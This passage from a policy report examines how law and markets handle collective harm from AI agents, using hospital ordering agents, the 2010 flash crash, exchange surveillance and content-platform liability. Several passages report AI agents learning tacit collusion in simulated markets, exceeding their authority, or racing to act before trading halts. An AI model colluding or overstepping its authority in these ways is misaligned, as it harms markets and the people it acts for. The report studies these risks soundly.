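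This helps victims, who get paid as long as one of the parties has enough money, but it does much less to prevent harm. If victims of the antibiotic shortage always sued the largest hospital, that hospital would order in stages and the other nine would not, for a total of 94. If it could then recover equal shares from the others, even that hospital would stop ordering in stages. Another objection is that the rule is less fair here than in the hunters' case, because both hunters were careless, while a hospital that had broken no rule could end up paying for all ten.

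The Supreme Court of California faced a harder case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills.

The court rejected three ways of holding the manufacturers liable:

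- It would not apply the rule from the hunters' case directly, because only five of the 200 companies were before it and quite possibly none of them had made the pills.
- It did not accept that the companies had acted together. They had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, but this is common in industry and does not show a shared plan.
- It would not hold the companies liable just for following the industry's safety standards. A federal court had suggested this approach in a case about six makers of blasting caps, but there were far more drug companies, and the government had helped to shape their standards.

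It refuses to treat copying as a shared plan, and the same reasoning would make it hard to sue ten hospitals whose agents had merely reacted in the same way to the same warning.

The court then created a rule called market-share liability. If the victim sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills in question. The judges reasoned that manufacturers could insure against the loss and spread its cost, and were best able to find defects. These reasons are close to the tests of who can pay for the harm, see it and stop it.

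Justice Richardson, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the injury, and that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share. The Supreme Court of California later had to consider whether a 10% share was substantial. Shavell also objects to the incentives, because a company whose drug is safer than its rivals' gets no credit for that under a rule based on sales alone.

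Market-share liability suits the antibiotic shortage even less. In the DES case, one company had made the pills in each lawsuit, but the evidence of which one had disappeared. Charging companies by market share meant that, over many lawsuits, each would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. In the shortage, all ten hospitals contributed, so there is no single culprit to identify. Charging them by their share of antibiotic purchases would just be another way to split the loss, and a hospital that ordered in stages might be charged as much as one that didn't, if both bought the same number of boxes in the end.

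Splitting the loss among the hospitals in proportion to the extra boxes each ordered all at once would work much better. A hospital that ordered in stages would owe nothing, and each of the others would expect to pay 10. But the court would need a record of every order, which the platform operator holds.

### Charging everyone for the whole loss

When nobody can observe individual orders, Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the loss. In Border's version, each team member receives a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. If one member slacks, everyone loses the bonus, so each has enough reason to work. Someone outside the team has to keep the unpaid money.

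Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied this to farms that drain into the same stream. An authority can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell how much came from each farm, and the weather changes the amount as well. In her scheme, each farm's payment depends on the pollution in the stream as a whole:

payment = t × (measured pollution − target) + k

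Here t is a rate and k is a fixed penalty that applies only when pollution is above the target. Below the target, the first part becomes a payment to the farm. The authority can use either part alone and can set different amounts for different farms. Economists call this kind of charge an ambient tax, a term Karp also uses for Segerson's proposal.

A simple version would charge each hospital the whole loss of 100 whenever there is a shortage. Ordering in stages then saves each hospital 10 in expected payments and costs it 4, so all ten do it. The regulator only needs to know whether the wholesaler ran out. The scheme also leaves the hospitals free to find a cheaper precaution, which Segerson counts as one of its main advantages.

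The drawback is that all ten hospitals would pay 100 each if a shortage occurred even though they had taken care, as might happen if a factory had to throw away a contaminated batch. The regulator would then collect 1,000 for a loss of 100. A fixed penalty of 40 per hospital would be just enough to make them order in stages, but it would still collect four times the loss. Segerson accepts that a farm may pay for influences outside its control. Paying farms for low pollution creates the opposite problem, because each farm gets credit for the whole improvement and the total payments can far exceed the improvement's value.

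The scheme also needs parties that can pay. A hospital that could pay at most 30 would save only 3 by ordering in stages, which is too little to make it do so. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmström's solution does not generally work when the members dislike risk. Hospitals that found the charges too frightening could also leave the platform, much as farmers, Segerson notes, could give up farming.

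A regulator might get some of the benefit of an ambient tax by only threatening to impose it. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied voluntary pollution control backed by such a threat. The design of the tax, and whether the authority can apply it retroactively, determine whether the cheapest set of precautions is the only stable outcome. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* instead has groups compete, and the group that contributes least pays the group that contributes most, so the payments balance. In an experiment, this raised contributions almost to the best level. It requires at least two comparable groups, which a single ordering platform may not have.

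### Giving the job to another layer

Getting ten hospitals to act is difficult, and relying on one platform operator might be easier. Suppose the operator can install a control that holds back suspiciously large orders during a warning. The control costs 15 and prevents 70% of shortages. This leaves an expected harm of 30, for a total of 45 including the control. An operator that bore 22% of the loss would have enough reason to install the control, since doing so would reduce its expected loss by 15.4, slightly more than the control costs.

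The model developer could instead change its model so that agents running on it order in stages. This costs 10 but works only for hospitals that use the model. If m is their share of the ten hospitals, the total is 10 + 100 × (1 − m). This is lower than the platform's 45 when m is above 65%, so at least seven of the ten hospitals would have to use the model.

| What happens | Cost of care | Expected harm left | Total |
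|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two hospitals order in stages | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| The developer changes a model that five hospitals use | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| The platform operator holds back large orders | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| All ten hospitals order in stages | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The developer changes a model that eight hospitals use | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The platform operator could also make ordering in stages a condition of access. It already receives every order, so it may be able to check compliance cheaply. The total then returns to 40, plus the cost of checking. Shavell calls such parties gatekeepers, because they can stop others from doing something risky by refusing them a service they need. His examples include a lender that withholds money and an architect who refuses to certify a building. But making gatekeepers liable raises legal costs, because there are more parties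 to sue.

The platform operator could also charge 10 for each enlarged order during a warning. Most hospitals would order in stages to avoid the fee. Shavell notes that charging a party in advance for expected harm can work even when the party could never pay for the harm itself. In his example, a firm with $100,000 takes a 1% risk of causing $1 million in damage. The firm can pay the expected harm of $10,000, even though it couldn't pay the full $1 million.

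### Which assumptions change the ranking

The totals are so close that small changes can reverse their order. If checking the hospitals' orders costs more than 5, the platform's own control is cheaper than a condition of access. It is also cheaper if just one hospital treats so many emergencies that waiting would cost it 12 instead of 4. That hospital should order everything at once, since waiting would reduce expected harm by only 10. The other nine spend 36 on care and an expected harm of 10 remains, for a total of 46. Forcing the tenth to wait as well would raise the total to 48.

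The example also assumes that the platform's control prevents the same proportion of shortages however the hospitals order. With the control in place, ordering in stages costs a hospital 4 but cuts the remaining harm by only 3. Combining measures would work better if they covered different hospitals. If seven hospitals used the changed model and the other three ordered in stages, the total would be 10 + 12, or 22. This is cheaper than either measure alone, but someone would still have to give those three a reason to order in stages.

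The assumption that each order adds equally to the risk matters even more. In the original story, the wholesaler had exactly 1,300 boxes, and four hospitals could have prevented the shortage by ordering in stages, at a total cost of 16. A developer could do it for 10 if just four of the hospitals used its model. Equal shares of the loss could also work, because once three hospitals have ordered in stages, a fourth can order in stages too and avoid a payment of 10 that it would otherwise be sure to make. Holmström's result doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that the total changes smoothly with each member's effort. But if fewer than three others are ordering in stages, a hospital gains nothing by joining them, so all ten may go on ordering 150 boxes at once.

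Finally, the totals don't show whether a party would want to act, or could pay for the harm if its efforts failed. If holding back orders cost the platform operator 20 in lost commission, it would install the control only if it had to bear half the loss, instead of just over a fifth. The total would still be 45, because the hospitals would keep the 20. A platform operator that could pay only 22 would have enough reason to install the control if it were fully liable, but it could cover less than a quarter of the harm when a shortage occurred despite the control.

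## How do stock exchanges handle harm that no single trader caused?

Stock exchanges are platform operators that receive every order and can hold orders back. They have hosted fast automated traders for decades, and in 2010 many traders contributed to a crash just by trading as they usually did. Since then, exchanges and their regulators have become much better at watching for this kind of harm and stopping it, but they have done far less about paying for it.

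### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their joint staff report.

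The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

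High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon resold them, often to each other. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only 200 to their holdings. This trading increased the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's algorithm sold faster when volume rose. For instance, if 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing the same contracts around, the algorithm sells 18,000.

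At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still submit or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through until an auction set a new starting price. Prices then steadied and rose, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. The main problem when prices were lowest was apparently a momentary lack of buyers.

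Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was sensible for any one firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price went through at placeholder quotes as low as one cent. The firms' separate pauses helped to cause this crisis, even though a pause that applied to everyone had just helped to end the first one.

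The flash crash is a slightly less pure case of collective harm than the antibiotic shortage. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of what all the investors reducing their positions sold. But these investors' sales exceeded purchases by investors on the other side by only 30,000, so the fund's order was large enough to account for the whole gap. The fund was like a hospital that stays within its budget but orders several times as much as any other.

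The high-frequency traders fit the definition better. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' trading followed the same pattern in relation to prices on 6 May as on the three days before. Inspecting the firms on a calm day would have revealed little about what they would do together in a crisis.

### A culprit, five years later

In April 2015, police in London arrested a trader named Navinder Sarao. He had been misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he intended to cancel, which is called spoofing. According to prosecutors, his program placed large sell orders that pushed the E-mini's price down, then he cancelled them and bought at the lower price (Fortune, 2016). Sarao pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $12.9 million. The CFTC found that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the flash crash. He received a year of home detention,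 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Prosecutors said that Sarao contributed to the instability that led to the crash, a weaker claim than saying he caused it. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded from order-book data that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' original explanation, a badly executed large sale in a market already under stress. According to the CFTC, Sarao tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times over five years, but only one of those days became known as the flash crash, which also counts against blaming him for it.

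Fraud and collective harm can therefore occur together, and catching the fraudster may leave most of the harm unexplained. Authorities took nearly five years to charge Sarao, even though the CFTC had access to records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade. The operator of the hospitals' ordering platform would have less information than the CFTC did.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 was much easier to attribute, as it would be if one hospital's agent exceeded its order limit. Knight, then one of the largest traders of US shares, missed one of its eight servers when it installed new software. Old code on that server kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. In a 2013 order, the SEC traced the loss to this error and to missing safeguards, and fined the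 firm $12 million. Knight bore the trading loss itself and needed a $400 million rescue from other investors.

### Who does what

Brokers make the first check. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted six months after the flash crash, requires brokers that give customers access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. They must block any that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes because of their price or size. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight. These checks work well against one faulty trader, but they don't catch ten orders that are reasonable individually and too large together. Even a very large order could pass if it was within the customer's credit limit and didn't look like a mistake.

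Stock exchanges can halt trading, and US law also requires them to enforce the rules on their own members. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this system, known as self-regulation. Self-regulation gives enforcement to organizations close to the trading data, but an exchange, like the ordering platform, earns money from the trading it polices.

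A trader can also place misleading orders on one exchange and profit on another. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees brokers, therefore monitors orders and trades across markets for abuse and disorder. The SEC and CFTC supervise the exchanges and can bring their own cases.

The EU divides the work in a similar way. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and set limits on orders. Article 48 requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, and to have members mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm used. Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges and trading firms to look for suspicious orders and report them to a national authority.

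### Following one alert

Suppose a trader places a large order to sell a stock through one broker, waits for the price to drop, buys through a second broker and then cancels the sell order. Neither broker sees the whole scheme. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, recalled that during the flash crash regulators had no consolidated record of orders that would have let them quickly see activity across brokers and exchanges. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed such a record, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges declared it complete only in July 2024.

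Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) whenever they receive, route, change, execute or cancel an order. Each report carries an identifier, which the CAT's processor uses to link the reports into a full history of each order. A separate customer code connects orders that the same customer placed through different brokers. Surveillance software can then compare a customer's cancelled sell order with the same customer's purchase and raise an alert.

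Next, an analyst has to decide whether the trader had an innocent reason to cancel. If the pattern still looks suspicious, the regulator asks the brokers for the customer's name, because the CAT no longer holds it. An investigator can then question the trader and look for evidence of intent. Regulators still use an older reporting system to get customer details, but it records only completed trades, so the cancelled order would not appear there.

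According to the SEC, the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. The 2016 plan had anticipated 58 billion records a day. The SEC estimated then that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Their 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly one dollar per million events if volumes are similar to those in 2024.

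Even so, the CAT would not have prevented the flash crash. Firms have until the next morning to report, so regulators can use it to reconstruct a crash but not to interrupt one. It also covers shares and options but not futures, so even today it would not include Sarao's orders or the futures trading in which the crash began.

An alert is meant to help an exchange find a culprit, but when ten ordinary sell orders together cause harm, tracing them identifies only ordinary investors. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) could still show how the orders combined, which would help an exchange set a better trading halt.

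### The audit trail in late 2026

The CAT is still running in December 2026, but regulators have narrowed it. In January, the SEC let exchanges remove the remaining names, addresses and other customer details from it. In March, the SEC approved further cuts. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes these as shorter data retention, less processing and fewer little-used functions.

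There has been a long fight over who should pay for the CAT. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, in which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. A Federal Register notice gives a rate of $0.000001 per share for the rest of 2026, so a broker pays only a tenth of a cent on a trade of 1,000 shares.

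On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and ask Congress to fund it, as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data, but to the SEC or a body it chooses. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

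Exchanges, brokers and large trading firms, which now pay for the CAT, all told the SEC that they would like Congress to pay instead. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, also argues that the current arrangement led to poor decisions and cost overruns. Public funding would end the dispute over how to split the cost, but it would make surveillance depend on the federal budget. Anyone who plans a common record of AI agents' actions should expect the same dispute over who pays.

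### Who paid for the crash?

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The cancelled trades involved 286 securities, according to the SEC chair's testimony that month.

The cutoff was rather arbitrary. If a share had cost $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17, $23 below the earlier price, did not. Cancelling a trade also helps the seller only by taking a bargain away from the buyer, who may already have sold the share to someone else.

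Some trading firms told investigators that during the crash they had worried that cancelled trades could leave them holding shares they thought they had sold. This gave them one reason to stop trading, which worsened the shortage of buyers. Uncertainty about who will bear a loss can add to the harm. Regulators later replaced the improvised 60% cutoff with clearer standards.

Investors can rarely recover such losses from an exchange. US courts give exchanges absolute immunity from damages claims over their regulatory acts, reasoning that the exchange is doing a job the SEC would otherwise do, and that the SEC would be immune. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court applied this immunity to a complaint about how Nasdaq announced that it was cancelling trades. An exchange that halted trading too late could probably claim the same immunity.

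The same court limited this immunity in *City of Providence v. Bats Global Markets* (2017). Investors alleged that exchanges had sold data feeds, server space next to the exchanges' computers, and special order types that gave high-speed traders an unfair advantage. The court held that the exchanges were acting as businesses in selling these, so immunity did not apply. It did not decide whether the exchanges had done anything wrong.

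Immunity is defensible because an exchange has seconds to decide on a halt, and every halt costs somebody money, so the threat of lawsuits might make it hesitate. But immunity removes one of the exchange's reasons to do the job well. Regulators can still impose fines, although these may be small next to the losses. When Nasdaq's systems failed during Facebook's first public share sale in 2012, the SEC fined it $10 million and Nasdaq offered up to $62 million in compensation. The bank UBS alone reported a loss of about $350 million.

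An exchange therefore has duties to prevent harm and watch for it, but little duty to pay for it. An ordering platform could have the same duties, but the tenth hospital would then need compensation from someone else.

### Do halts and price bands work?

The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked, but it is a single case, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The SEC soon tried a similar rule that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Price bands later replaced this rule. They block trades outside a range around the recent average price, and trading stops only if the price stays at the edge of that range.

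Price bands can also cause trouble when many take effect at once. On 24 August 2015, they led to 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds. The value of such a fund depends on the shares it holds, so it is harder to work out when those shares are not trading normally.

US exchanges also pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. A pause gives buyers time to return if they left out of confusion, but it can't do much to stop a fall caused by bad news.

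China's experience was worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first day of the rule, and again three days later within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model in which the price becomes more volatile as it approaches the limit, and so more likely to reach it.

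AI agents might be especially likely to rush to act before a halt. In the commuting experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents did badly because they reacted to what they expected other agents to do. If hospitals' agents knew that the platform would stop taking antibiotic orders once stocks fell to 300 boxes, some might order early. The platform could instead ration each hospital's orders as soon as a warning appeared, so that agents would gain less by ordering early.

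### Trading algorithms that learn

Halts and the usual alerts would miss a harm that builds up quietly. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several traders had private information about an asset's value. Each trader used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions bring. The traders could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which raised their profits.

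The algorithms learned to trade cautiously in two ways. When there was little random trading, each could tell fairly well from the price what the others were doing. If one started trading aggressively, the price moved and the others responded by trading aggressively too, which made the change unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, this kind of punishment didn't work, but the algorithms still ended up cautious. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithm then stopped trying it, even though it would have been profitable on average. Because all the algorithms learned in the same flawed way, they all profited from each other's caution.

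In both cases the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the traders knew. A surveillance team would see only several firms trading moderately, with no secret messages, fake orders or sudden price moves. An exchange could therefore have excellent records and still not know which pattern to look for. The traders were simple learning programs in a simulation, so the result does not show that such collusion is happening on real exchanges.

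Supervisors have started to worry about similar effects. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warned brokers about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. These are mainly faults in one firm's agent, though, and brokers can fix them without making the whole market safer.

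In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI. Such tests would come closer to addressing collective harm, because they could put many firms through the same shock to examine how their reactions combine.

### Could the same system work for AI agents?

Exchanges can do all this because trading on them is unusually orderly. The hospitals' ordering platform could reproduce much of that structure, but agents that meet on the open internet have very little of it.

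| Condition | Stock exchange | Ordering platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Only members can trade directly | Operator can require registration | Anyone can take part |
| Identity | Brokers know their customers | Operator can check each hospital | Often unknown |
| Standard messages | Every order has a fixed format | Orders can have one, but negotiations may not | No common format |
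| One clock | Firms synchronise their clocks | Operator can time orders as they arrive | No common duty |
| Visible price | Exchanges publish prices continuously | Operator can publish prices and stock levels | Scattered or missing |

Because an exchange controls who can trade on it, it can threaten to remove members that ignore its rules. Brokers must also answer for the customers they let in. Losing access to a single website is a weaker threat to an AI agent, because the agent can try another.

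AI agents are harder to identify than investors, because identifying one means knowing at least which organisation it works for, which software it is and which model it runs on. The EU's algorithm labels provide some of this information for trading firms, but a label that identifies a trading algorithm may not show that ten firms rely on the same model. Identity systems for AI agents could fill this gap if deployers had to use them.

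A common clock is probably the easiest condition to meet. Legis1 reports that the SEC's November proposal would require most trading firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of the official time, or one second for manual orders. Hospital orders arrive much more slowly than share orders, so ordinary server clocks should be good enough. Message formats are a bigger problem. Software can add up the prices and quantities in share orders, but two agents may negotiate in free text, and someone then has to work out what they agreed before adding anything up.

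Every trader can learn about the market from the visible price, and the exchange can use it to trigger a halt. Even exchanges can't assume they will always have good price data. In 2026 the SEC proposed dropping some of the rules on how exchanges treat each other's quotes, and XBRL International cautions that this could reduce the quality of the combined price data. An ordering platform could use the ratio of orders to stock instead of a price. It is much less clear what number an operator could use to detect a bad habit spreading among coding agents.

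Exchanges can also often undo the harm. Shares and money change hands some time after a trade, so in 2010 exchanges could cancel thousands of trades that same evening. The ordering platform could cancel orders too, but only until the boxes left the warehouse.

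## What happened when the law made content platforms answer for their users?

Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces, unlike stock exchanges, deal with millions of strangers who can post almost anything. For thirty years, courts and legislators have argued about intermediary liability, a service's legal responsibility for what its users do through it. They have tried giving platforms immunity, protecting them until someone reports a problem, and requiring them to look for harmful patterns across the whole service. Legislators designed the immunity and reporting rules for single bad posts, and they work badly for collective harm. The duty to look for patterns suits collective harm much better, but EU regulators imposed their first fine for breaching it only in May 2026.

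### Immunity, even after a complaint

In the early 1990s, moderating posts could increase a US platform's legal risk. In 1991, a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, like a bookshop that can't read every book it sells. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it screened posts, which meant it could be responsible for the ones it missed.

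Congress removed this risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. A separate clause protects platforms that remove material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims.

In 1995, an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he received a flood of abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to the company repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after he had told it about the posts. The judges worried that if a complaint could create liability,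 platforms would delete whatever anyone complained about.

With this kind of immunity, the operator of the hospitals' ordering platform could watch orders pass 1,300 boxes, do nothing, and not have to compensate the tenth hospital. It might still step in to keep its customers. Social networks moderate a great deal despite Section 230, because users and advertisers want them to.

### Protection that ends with a notice

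For copyright, Congress chose a different rule. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998), a platform that hosts users' material is safe from damages only if it responds to complaints. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbour. The procedure has four steps:

- The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and where the copy is.
- The platform promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
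- The user can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
- The platform then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies a similar rule to every kind of illegal content. Articles 4 and 5 protect companies that only carry data or store temporary copies of it. Under Article 6, a host loses its protection if it knows of illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Article 7 lets platforms search for illegal content voluntarily without losing protection. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send. Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)* describes this ban as Europe-wide.

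A notice has to identify specific material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the evidence included surveys in which YouTube's own staff estimated that 75–80% of streams contained copyrighted material. A federal appeals court still held that general awareness was not enough to end the protection and that YouTube had to know about particular videos.

If the tenth hospital sent the ordering platform a notice of this kind, it would have to name an unlawful order, and none of the orders is unlawful. Even if the operator cancelled one of the orders for 150 boxes, the other nine would total 1,350, still more than the wholesaler has, and a blameless hospital would get nothing. The tenth hospital would also discover the problem only when its order failed, and by then the boxes might have left the warehouse.

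The operator would not necessarily owe anything if it ignored the notice, either. A safe harbour only blocks claims that might otherwise succeed, so someone suing a platform that has lost its protection must still find a law that makes the platform pay.

### A duty to examine the whole service

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whether or not anyone has reported a post. Very large services are those that reach 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people, each month (Peers, 2026). They must assess these risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive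 body, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that trouble at one institution will spread to others. The DSA uses the term for a list of social harms. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* summarizes them as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public security, elections and civic discourse, public health, wellbeing and the safety of minors. A medicine shortage could count as a harm to public health, but a rise in petrol prices would be harder to include.

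The duty suits collective harm because only one of the listed risks has to involve anything illegal. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the DSA, also covers risks that come from "the use made of their services", so lawful use can contribute to a risk it covers. An operator can often look for such risks without checking whether each item is illegal. In the hospital example, the operator only has to add up ten numbers, which would be hard to describe as general monitoring of users for unlawful acts.

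Article 34 also requires companies to consider intentional manipulation of their service, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", according to the text reprinted by the compliance firm Prighter. That would cover a trader who secretly controlled ten hospital accounts, but not ten real hospitals with ordinary AI purchasing agents. The article's broader words about use matter more for those hospitals.

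The European Commission's case against the marketplace Temu shows what an assessment should involve. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. When an independent testing organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu had also not properly examined whether its recommendations helped to spread illegal products.

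An ordering platform with a similar duty would have to examine how its own features affect orders. Its shortage warnings would be a good place to start, because in a simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, adding one sentence to a broadcast sent nearly all the commuters onto one road.

The chargers in the Temu case were each unsafe, but a newer case against TikTok involves harm that builds up over many videos. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the alleged harm comes from endless, repeated exposure to similar videos, so a complaint about any one of them could miss it. This harm is still easier to attribute than the antibiotic shortage because TikTok's own algorithm orders the videos.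 TikTok can challenge the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

### Finding a network when every post is allowed

Platforms have for years looked for what Facebook calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together and use fake identities to mislead people about who is behind them. Each post may be allowed, because anyone can praise a government or criticise a protest, but the hidden coordination breaks the rules.

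*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes a general way to detect coordinated accounts. Software records each account's activity, such as the images it posts, the order of its hashtags or the times when it is active. It then links accounts whose activity is unusually similar, giving less weight to features that many unrelated people share, and identifies clusters of linked accounts. An investigator still has to find out who runs them, since similar behaviour doesn't prove common control.

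In August 2023, Meta announced that it had removed a Chinese network of 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. The people running it were spread across China, but clusters of accounts shared internet connections and posted in bursts during Beijing office hours, with breaks for lunch and supper. By the end of 2022, Meta had reported removing more than 200 covert networks in about five years. Facebook blocks individual fake accounts on a much larger scale and by cruder methods. It disabled about 2.2 billion in the first three months of 2019, mostly within minutes of registration.

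Facebook has mistakenly removed legitimate activity and has also been slow to stop fake activity. In July 2018, it deleted the event page for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington because a fake account had created the page. By then, five genuine groups were helping to host the event and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, said the company took nearly a year to act after she reported a network of fake engagement that promoted the president of Honduras.

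AI agents would probably cause more false alarms than human users would. Two strangers who post the same odd phrase in the same minute may be working together, but two agents running on the same model might produce the same phrase without any contact, as many of Anthropic's agents did when they chose the same names for their code branches.

An investigator who mistook the ten hospitals for one buyer could correct the mistake by checking who owned the accounts. The rule against inauthentic behaviour would then no longer apply, but the tenth hospital would still have no antibiotics. In September 2021, Facebook announced a rule for groups of mostly genuine accounts when it removed fewer than 150 accounts, pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions. That rule covers groups that organise to break Facebook's other rules repeatedly, so it doesn't apply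 to a group whose members all comply.

### How platforms responded to the rules

Notice rules encourage platforms to remove too much, because a platform usually loses nothing by deleting a lawful post but may lose a lot of money by keeping an unlawful one. Nas (2004) tested this in *The Multatuli Project*, for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. She put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on the servers of ten Dutch internet providers and complained to them in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven of the ten took it down.

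Many real complaints are wrong too. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million takedown requests. In about 4%, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. These figures measure senders' errors, and platforms may have caught some of them.

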